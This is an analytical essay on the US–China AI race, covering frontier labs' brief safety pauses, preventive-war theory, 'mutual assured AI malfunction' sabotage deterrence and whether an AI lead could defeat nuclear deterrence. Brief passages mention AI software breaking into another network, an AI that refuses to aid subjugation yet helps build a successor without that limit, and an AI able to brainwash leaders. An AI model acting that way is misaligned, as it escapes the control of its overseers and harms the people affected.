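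The companies also had little lead over each other. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), from a firm that compares AI models, gave the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same score, 53 points, in early September. In the Armstrong model, a developer with no lead takes no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic still took some, probably because the incidents changed their view of the danger, which the model treats as fixed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta, whose models were not at the top of that index, also delayed a release over safety and security concerns.

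The companies may also have had other motives for pausing. A company whose software has broken into someone else's network has to think about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and might pause for those reasons even if it thought the wider danger was small. Both companies also had incidents in the same summer, so each may have expected to lose less ground by pausing because the other would be busy with repairs.

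The incidents probably caused the pauses, and the lead at most made it easier to pause. Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead, so OpenAI could stop in August with little fear that a Chinese developer would pass it. No American company had to decide whether to pause with a Chinese rival only days behind, so we don't know whether the same incidents would have led to pauses then.

OpenAI's August pause also took too little time to show how a company would behave if caution required a long delay. Under the equation Gan fits to the effect of a pause, a single developer that stops completely for 12 months at the start of the period of rapid progress lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. A complete stop of two weeks lowers it only to about 74%, and the August pause was partial. However, such a pause is mainly meant to repair a specific fault, and the model doesn't capture the value of that.

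Many ordinary precautions would not need a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means a pace 1–2% slower, the delay would be less than two weeks over 18 months. The size of the lead becomes important for pauses of many months, which no leading developer has yet taken.

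Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed longer restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators may cause some delay, but they don't require a company to give up its place in the race. The other two steps, which would slow development, depend on what rivals do. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared.

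IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Their request fits Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Relying on international coordination also means that the longest pauses under discussion depend on China's agreement, however many months ahead the United States may be.

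## Would a wide lead invite a preventive attack?

In the race models, a follower that falls far behind slows down or drops out. A government in that position could instead attack the leader's AI programme while it still has the strength. A lead long enough to let American developers be careful might also convince Beijing that it will soon be at Washington's mercy.

### The promise a rising power can't make

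War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement is nearly always better for both than fighting. One reason governments sometimes fail to reach one, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that they bluff about their strength and resolve. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which two governments can find terms that suit them both today but still fight because one of them will be able to break those terms later.

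A shift in power makes it hard to trust promises about the future. Suppose the United States promises that, once it has AGI, it will respect China's interests as much as it does now. AGI could give it the power to break that promise and impose harsher terms. The president who makes the promise may be sincere, but China has to guess how a much stronger America will behave, perhaps under a different president. If China expects the worst, it may choose to fight now, even though a binding promise would leave both countries better off than a war.

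Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that a large and fast enough shift in power can make bargaining collapse into war even when each side knows exactly what the other's strength and aims are. Better intelligence can reduce the danger from bluffing, but it can't remove this cause of war.

### When does attacking pay?

This simplified version of the argument uses invented numbers to illustrate what must be true for a preventive attack to benefit the attacker.

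Two countries divide something they both want, such as influence in Asia. What they divide today is worth 1, and everything they will divide later is worth D. The winner of a war now would get all of it. The follower would win with probability p, but if it waits, that probability will fall by s. War would do the follower harm worth c.

1. If the follower attacks now, it can expect p + Dp − c.
2. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole of today's stake, which is worth 1.
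3. Later, the follower can expect only the share that its reduced power will secure, which is worth D(p − s).
4. Attacking is therefore better than the most generous possible peace if D·s is greater than 1 − p + c.

The left side of this condition is what the follower loses by waiting. On the right, 1 − p is the most the leader can offer today beyond what the follower could win by fighting, and c is what the follower saves by not fighting.

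With p = 0.3, D = 5 and c = 0.2, the right side is 0.9. The follower attacks if it expects its chance of prevailing to fall by more than 18 percentage points, from 30% to below 12%. With c = 1 instead, the right side is 1.7. The follower would lose only 1.5 even if its chance fell to zero, so no possible fall would make war worthwhile.

The next table gives the fall needed for other starting positions, with D still at 5.

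| Chance of prevailing today | Fall needed if war costs 0.2 | Fall needed if war costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No fall is large enough | No fall is large enough |
| 30% | 18 points | No fall is large enough |
| 50% | 14 points | 30 points |
| 80% | 8 points | 24 points |

The follower's motive to attack comes from expecting the gap to widen, not from the gap's current size. A side that is already very weak has little more to lose by waiting and would probably lose the war. So a wide lead that has stopped growing gives the follower less reason to attack than a narrower one that it expects to widen quickly. The dangerous period is when the follower can still fight but expects to lose that ability soon.

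The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose each round of the model lasts a year, war costs 0.2, and the follower, starting at 30%, expects to lose 24 points. If it expects to lose them all next year, it attacks now. If it expects to lose six points a year for four years, it can wait each time and still fight a year later at only slightly worse odds. No single year's fall is large enough to make war the better choice, provided the leader offers enough in the meantime.

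That last condition is demanding because the formula assumes the leader would concede everything in dispute today if it had to, and real governments rarely come close to that. If the leader offers only the share that matches the follower's present power, the term 1 − p drops out, and the follower gains from attacking whenever D·s is greater than c. A fall of four points is then enough when c is 0.2, and a fall of 20 points is enough when c is 1. The follower can therefore gain from a war that would never be worth fighting if the leader were willing to concede more. American policy at the end of 2026 looks closer to the case where the leader offers no extra concessions, since the November chip rule takes away computing power that Chinese developers had been renting abroad.

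An attack is less attractive if the follower expects to recover, because D then shrinks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that American rivals might expect to eventually catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage. In the example with p = 0.3 and c = 0.2, no fall is large enough to make an attack attractive once D is below 3.

The formula also treats an attack as a decisive war, but most attacks on an AI programme would only delay it. If an attack had a 50% chance of preventing the fall and otherwise achieved nothing, the fall needed in the same example would double to 36 points, which is more than a follower starting at 30% could lose.

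### Could the leader make a believable promise?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Political scientists have long studied how governments prove their intentions by making sacrifices. Most of that work is about threats, and Patell and Guest find that some of the usual methods fail when a government is trying to reassure a rival.

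The United States cannot prove its goodwill to China by spending money. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 1 to the United States, and dominating its rivals is worth another 5 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 1 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 6, because it would avoid the war and go on to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would, so such a payment would not show China which kind of government it faces.

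A public pledge works differently, because the government faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. The pledge is credible only if the embarrassment of breaking it would outweigh the gains from dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

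Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. In their model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the deposit is worth at least as much as dominance, which the example values at 5. If AI made the economy grow very fast, a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial by the time it mattered. The deposit would also have to be held somewhere that a country with a decisive advantage couldn't simply take it back.

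The United States could instead try to give up the option altogether, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help subjugate other countries. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. China would also need to confirm that the systems it knew about behaved this way and that the United States had no others. Even then, a system with this restriction might help design a successor without it.

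Patell and Guest also extend their model to a restrained government that may turn aggressive by the time it gains a decisive advantage. The rival then holds back only if the chance of this change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance above 10% is enough to make the rival attack. It would be hard for a country that elects a president every four years to keep the chance that low.

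By the same arithmetic, even partial reassurance could be enough. To fear domination, China has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it to threaten China's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders give each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The combined chance is 12.5%, which is above the 10% limit. If American measures lowered only the last figure to 30%, the combined chance would be 7.5%, and China would hold back. Patell and Guest similarly conclude, without using these numbers, that it is hard to convince a rival of American restraint if the rival is certain that America will gain such power, and more feasible if the rival has realistic doubts.

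### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI and examined three scenarios. RAND also published the study, under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables that they think determine the pressure to attack:

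- the size, speed and other features of the expected shift in power
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The first three correspond to parts of the simple formula. The fourth changes how a government weighs the losses from war. If leaders believe war is inevitable, attacking now only moves it to a time when their odds are better.

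Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to stop a rival from getting it. They base this on reasoning rather than statistics, since nobody has data on AGI races.

The formula suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose a country that alone has AGI would win a war with 80% probability, and expects this to drop to 50% once its rival has AGI too. That 30-point drop exceeds the 24 points needed to justify a war that costs 1. At the same cost, a follower with a 30% chance would never attack. The country with the monopoly also knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, while a follower trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. On this view, a wide American lead might prompt the United States to attack when China was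 about to catch up.

According to the passages in Import AI, Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) produced a similar pattern. Participants played senior American officials managing an AI crisis, and those who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first favoured a more aggressive response. Role-players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, so the exercise is better evidence about how beliefs affect advice than about what a president would do.

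Import AI argues that people who brief governments face a dilemma, because officials need to understand how powerful AI might become, but the more firmly they believe in its potential, the more reason they have to launch a preventive attack.

Leaders in both countries show little sign of holding these beliefs yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mazarr wrote that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. He added that most reports on Chinese official thinking found no fear that a moment of profound disadvantage was approaching. Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual.

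Mazarr, who works at RAND, thinks they are right. He expects superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he expects many of its benefits to take years to turn into usable power. In the formula, each year's fall would be small. But he accepts that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change leaders' minds. His account of their views also predates the hacking incidents of summer 2026 and the autumn's tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, either of which could have made the American lead look more threatening.

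### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider sabotage much more likely. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they coined the term *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) for a form of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

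Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. If the rival kept control of the system, it could use it to dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system itself would be the danger. A superpower would therefore not accept a large disadvantage. Because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, they think that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that MAIM will become the default as governments recognise the possibility.

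If the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is right, a very wide lead would not last, because the follower would cut it short. A leader that understood this would see no point in trying for one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lays out the argument starting from a premise about what China would expect to happen to it if the United States alone got superintelligence. The evidence that Chinese leaders see the contest as gradual therefore counts against MAIM as a description of the present, although they could change their minds.

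Within days, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They questioned whether the threat was believable, and Mazarr repeats their objections in a later essay. Each country has hundreds of relevant targets, and they think neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat also gives states a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking.

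They worried most about what would happen if both governments took the doctrine seriously, and called the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, knowing that if it waited too long, it might lose the chance to act.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. MAIM instead requires both sides to be ready to strike first, which creates the incentive to do so that defines crisis instability.

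Other critics focus on the missing threshold. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act is clear. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal doesn't yet meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond if someone crosses it.

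Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without a written doctrine, so the useful task is to add measures that make those threats less dangerous. Measures in the original proposal included agreeing on how a confrontation would escalate, building large data centres far from cities, and distinguishing destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI.

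They also reject the main alternative, which is trust. Patell and Guest quote them as saying that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and object that this argument leaves out the possibility that a government could build such trust on purpose.

The reply partly answers the charge of recklessness, since a doctrine can't be blamed for an impulse that already exists, but it is less convincing on whether the threat would deter. Suppose, in the simple formula, that the follower expects to lose 20 points, the leader offers it nothing, and D is 5. Covert sabotage that costs the follower 0.05 and saves it two of those points is worth doing, because two points are worth 0.1. But the leader still keeps nine-tenths of its expected gain, so the threat of such sabotage will hardly make it stop. An attack that destroyed most of the programme would be a real deterrent, but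 it would also risk a major war, possibly a nuclear one, and the leader might well doubt that the follower would go through with it. The rivals may end up with a steady level of sabotage that deters nobody and could still set off a crisis if one side discovers it at a bad moment.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, so he also wants the United States to improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind, and protect its AI infrastructure by dispersing, concealing and hardening it. With this protection in place, a rival would have to expect a larger loss of power before an attack was justified. But a rival that can't see what is in a hidden data centre may assume the worst.

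### Which side attacks?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are probably the closest precedent, because the attackers were also trying to stop a technology from changing the balance of power. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. They interpreted all three as signs of how threatening the other country's bomb would be.

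In past attacks on nuclear sites, the attacker was usually the stronger side. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran and Iraq were exceptions, since they were evenly matched and already at war when each bombed the other's reactors in the 1980s. The general pattern fits the formula, because a side with an 80% chance of prevailing needs a much smaller expected loss from waiting to justify an attack than a side with a 30% chance does. A strong attacker also has less to fear from retaliation.

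The choice of cases accounts for part of this pattern. Fuhrmann and Kreps included only targets without nuclear weapons, so their data can't show how often a weaker state attacks a nuclear-armed one. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Perhaps the closest case is from 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, five years after China's first nuclear test. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though it was much stronger than China.

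The United States, as the leading power, had considered such an attack on the same programme a few years earlier. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed its deliberations from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

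In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger. He also expected an attack to do serious political damage and thought it might only delay the programme. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, although they left open acting if the two countries were already at war. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

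The United States was far enough ahead to attack at relatively low military risk, but decided that it had too little to gain. Robert Johnson argued against an attack mainly because he expected only a small shift in power. He also pointed to the downsides of an attack and doubted that it would work. A president who believed that Chinese AGI would end American military superiority could not consider the shift small, even if the other two objections still held.

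A weaker state can also strike first if it expects to become much weaker. When Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, its leaders knew that American industry was far larger than theirs and that a huge American shipbuilding programme would soon turn the naval balance against them. An American oil embargo was draining their reserves, and many of them had come to see war as unavoidable. They attacked despite the large gap because they expected it to grow and saw no acceptable terms on offer. Japan did not face a nuclear-armed opponent, which limits the comparison. But the case suggests that a follower may not accept its position even when the leader is far ahead, particularly if the leader is also cutting off something the follower needs.

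### American strikes on a Chinese lead

Since the stronger side has more often been the one to attack, it matters what Washington would do if it began to lose its lead. Jacob Stokes considers this case in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by CNAS, a Washington research institute. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He then examines the choices both governments would face while both are pursuing it, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do.

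Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough and be the first to approach or reach AGI. He points to its advances in robotics and other AI that operates in the physical world. In that case, he writes, the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has finished building it. His formal recommendation is more cautious. He wants the government to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

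Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI, so the bombing is better evidence that data centres are exposed than that a government would start a war to destroy them.

Other parts of Stokes's study weaken the case for striking. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would first have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, which might not always work. He also warns that governments may not be able to tell when AGI has arrived. If the shift in power were slow and uncertain, the United States would have time to catch up, copy the technology or negotiate, and striking a nuclear-armed country would be a very dangerous way to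 avoid a loss that might never come. The decision would depend on whether the president expected such a gradual shift or a sudden defeat.

Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the central aim it is in Silicon Valley. If that changes, Chinese planners could apply his reasoning to their own position, since the United States is ahead now. They would also have an American study that treats strikes on a rival's data centres as an option worth planning for, and might take it as evidence of how Washington would use a decisive advantage.

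## Can an AI lead overcome nuclear deterrence?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which may limit what either could do with an AI lead. A follower that can destroy some of the leader's cities is very dangerous to invade and hard to blackmail, however far behind it is in AI. A follower's motive for preventive attack is the fear of ending up at the leader's mercy. That fear therefore makes most sense if an AI lead could also remove the follower's nuclear deterrent.

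### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died and the coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

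Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so each year of AI lead would be worth at least ten years of ordinary military progress. At ten to one, a lead of two or three years would match the 20- to 30-year gap in military technology in the Gulf War, but the present US lead of seven or eight months would be worth only about six or seven years. Aschenbrenner adds that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough, because one side could have roughly human-level systems while the other had far superior ones.

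The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks that a technological lead can overcome nuclear deterrence, mainly because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Stephen Biddle also argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone doesn't explain the lopsided result, because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, that better-trained opponents could exploit.

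Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive even against a nuclear state, and his examples suggest three ways to disarm one:

- **Finding and destroying its weapons.** Better sensors might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones might slip in to sabotage them.
- **Defeating its missiles.** Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile.
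- **Disabling its command.** Hacking or attacks on leaders might prevent the order to fire from getting through.

During an Iranian attack on Israel, missile defences reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

### Fearon's reply

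James Fearon disputes all of this in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. He starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate another country's people without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Today its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it disarm despite having thousands more warheads. By the same reasoning, AGI could make a country vastly richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the country would need a strike that destroyed the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

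A disarming strike would have to hit several submarines at the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads. Thousands of steps would have to go right. Because nobody can rehearse such an attack under realistic conditions, the attacker would have to rely on simulations built on assumptions it couldn't check. AGI might improve the simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether they had become better or more misleading.

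A hypothetical example shows how reliable a disarming strike would have to be. Suppose the follower keeps 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one weapon survives is 87%. At 99.9% per weapon, it is still 18%. At 80%, about 40 weapons would survive. An attacker that can't test its plan doesn't know which of these success rates to expect.

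The follower can also make the task harder, often cheaply. It can deploy decoys, which the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) could make the search for real weapons computationally intractable. It can move its forces at random, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict where they would be. Fearon passes on a suggestion that submarines could shelter in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

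Hacking a state's nuclear command system would probably disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the system recovered. A state can protect itself by disconnecting its nuclear controls from outside networks and issuing printed tables of random codes.

Missile defence faces similar problems. Attackers can use decoys, make their missiles change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Fearon notes that traffickers already move huge volumes of drugs across borders, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

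He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object more broadly to setting a threat aside because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

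This is a fair warning against certainty, but it also applies to the attacker. A president considering a disarming strike would have to risk American cities on a plan that no human could fully understand or test, trusting the AI that designed it. Uncertainty about superintelligence therefore gives the leader a stronger reason not to attack than it gives the follower to worry.

### Has counterforce been getting easier?

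Fearon's argument applies to states that have arranged their nuclear forces well, and not every state has. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American *counterforce* strike on Russia, meaning an attack on its weapons rather than its cities. They concluded that the strike had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. American missiles had become more accurate, while Russia's forces had shrunk and its submarines seldom went to sea. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that nuclear forces in general were becoming more vulnerable. States protect their weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them, but better accuracy makes hardening less effective, and better sensors make hiding more difficult.

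AI could speed up the second trend, since it is good at finding patterns in large amounts of sensor data. But Lieber and Press's 2006 result depends on surprise. They assumed that Russian forces were at normal peacetime readiness, with most submarines in port and most mobile missiles in their garrisons. Fearon's complaint about testing also applies to their model, because nobody has ever tried such an attack.

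China's nuclear build-up after 2006 mostly supports Fearon. In 2006 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the mainland United States. By mid-2024 the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads, and it had built hundreds of new missile silos. China felt exposed and expanded its arsenal, but doing so took years.

The dispute therefore depends partly on timing. A follower could disconnect its command systems or deploy decoys fairly quickly, but new submarines take many years to build. A lead threatens deterrence most if the leader can turn discoveries into working weapons faster than the follower can adapt. Fearon expects the leader to face delays too, because even a brilliantly designed weapon needs factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would have to remove most of those delays. On present evidence, Fearon's argument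 about a planned attack is more convincing, and a US lead of less than a year is far too short for a disarming strike.

### How fear of a first strike could start a war

Miles Brundage, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, worries that if a government believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent, the urge to strike first could become overwhelming, even on incomplete information. He calls this pre-emptive war, although it is closer to preventive war. The Cold War superpowers had many years to develop the ideas and agreements that made their rivalry somewhat stable, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months.

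A perceived lead could also lead to war in a crisis, when neither side had planned one:

1. The two governments confront each other over something else, such as Taiwan. The follower suspects that the leader's AI can track its submarines or cut its missiles off from their commanders.
2. The follower can't rule this out. Rendall and colleagues point out that a secret cyberattack could already have compromised a state's systems without its knowledge.
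3. To make sure it can retaliate, the follower raises its alert level. It sends submarines to sea, moves mobile missiles out of their garrisons, and perhaps lets local officers fire if they lose contact with the capital.
4. The leader sees these movements, which look much the same whether the follower is protecting its weapons or preparing to use them. The leader also knows that dispersed weapons are harder to find, so any chance it has of disarming the follower is shrinking.
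5. The leader raises its own alert level or considers striking at once. The follower takes this as confirmation of its original fear.

At the third step, the follower might automate part of the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Automation ends the fear that nobody will be left to give the order, but it also removes people who might recognise a false alarm. If both sides automate, they could go through the last three steps before their leaders had time to talk. Brundage calls this a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading played a large part.

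A simple inequality shows why beliefs about the lead matter in a crisis. Suppose a country loses F if it strikes first, S if its rival does, and nothing if neither strikes. If the country thinks its rival will strike with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is qS. Striking first has a lower expected loss if q is greater than F/S.

When both arsenals are secure, striking first does little to reduce the damage a country suffers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government expects damage of 95 if it strikes first (F) and 100 if it is struck first (S). It would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming for striking first to reduce its expected damage. If the leader believed its AI could destroy much of the follower's arsenal, its F might fall to 40, and a suspicion of just over 40% would be enough. Knowing this, the follower would raise its own estimate of the chance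 of an attack (q). This could happen even if the leader had no disarming capability and didn't believe it had one, as long as the follower thought the leader believed it.

This danger differs from the preventive motive because the inequality does not include the long-term balance of power. A government that is content with that balance may still fire in a crisis because of what it expects in the next hour. A wide lead that has stopped growing gives the follower little reason for a preventive attack, but it could still make a crisis more dangerous.

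Fearon identifies one effect that could make a crisis more stable. If each side suspects that the other has hacked its forces, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, so both may be less willing to start one. He expects this caution to help only if the two sides are about equally vulnerable. The effect disappears if the leader can clear intruders from its own systems and disable the follower's.

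### Does nuclear superiority help in a crisis?

Even if a disarming strike is impossible, an AI lead might help a state get its way. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

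Suppose a country would gain 1 by winning a dispute rather than giving way, and would lose 9 in a nuclear war. It should accept a risk of war of up to 10%, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 then balances a 10% chance of losing 9. An advantage that cut its expected loss from 9 to 4 would raise that limit to 20%. But a weaker rival that stood to lose 9 and gain 3 would accept up to 25%, and so could hold out longer.

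Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that superiority helps in this way, by making a state more willing to run risks. In a blog post about the article, Kroenig (2013) defines superiority as having a larger arsenal than the opponent. He tested the theory on 52 cases of one nuclear state facing another in a crisis, and found that states with the larger arsenal were more likely to win. The result held after he controlled for conventional military strength and for the possibility that states choose which crises to enter. He also found some evidence that the political stakes affected the outcome, as the auction comparison would suggest.

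*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, reached a more sceptical conclusion in the same issue of *International Organization*. It examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states, even after allowing for possible selection effects. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them to enforce a demand would seriously damage the interests of the state that made it.

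Both findings can be true. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones in crises between nuclear states, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and looked only at demands for change. Superiority might help a government stand firm in a dispute with a nuclear rival without helping it extract concessions.

Kroenig's sample is also small and repeats the same few countries, so one or two unusual rivalries could strongly influence the result. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, responded to the two articles by shifting attention from the size of an arsenal to whether it could survive an attack. A later study, *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, examined whether the balance affects who starts a crisis, and its results also cast doubt on the view that superiority matters. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States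 Make of It* (Logan, 2022) describes the statistical findings as conflicting.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the disagreement arises because crises don't all work the same way. Only some give a side a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and leaders control events better in some than in others. Studies that average across different kinds of crises can get different answers depending on which cases they include.

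This research is of limited help in judging an AI lead. It mostly measures superiority by counting warheads, while an AI lead would matter mainly by changing how many of the follower's weapons could survive an attack and get through defenses. The leading state shouldn't assume that superior AI would make a nuclear rival back down, particularly over something the rival cares about more, as may well be true of China and Taiwan.

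### What follows if Fearon is right

If no AI lead can remove a secure nuclear deterrent, the size of the lead matters less for whether the two powers go to war. The follower has less to fear from waiting because it can still resist demands that threaten its survival, and attacking the leader would risk nuclear retaliation. It therefore has less reason to launch a preventive attack. The leader also has less to gain from launching one.

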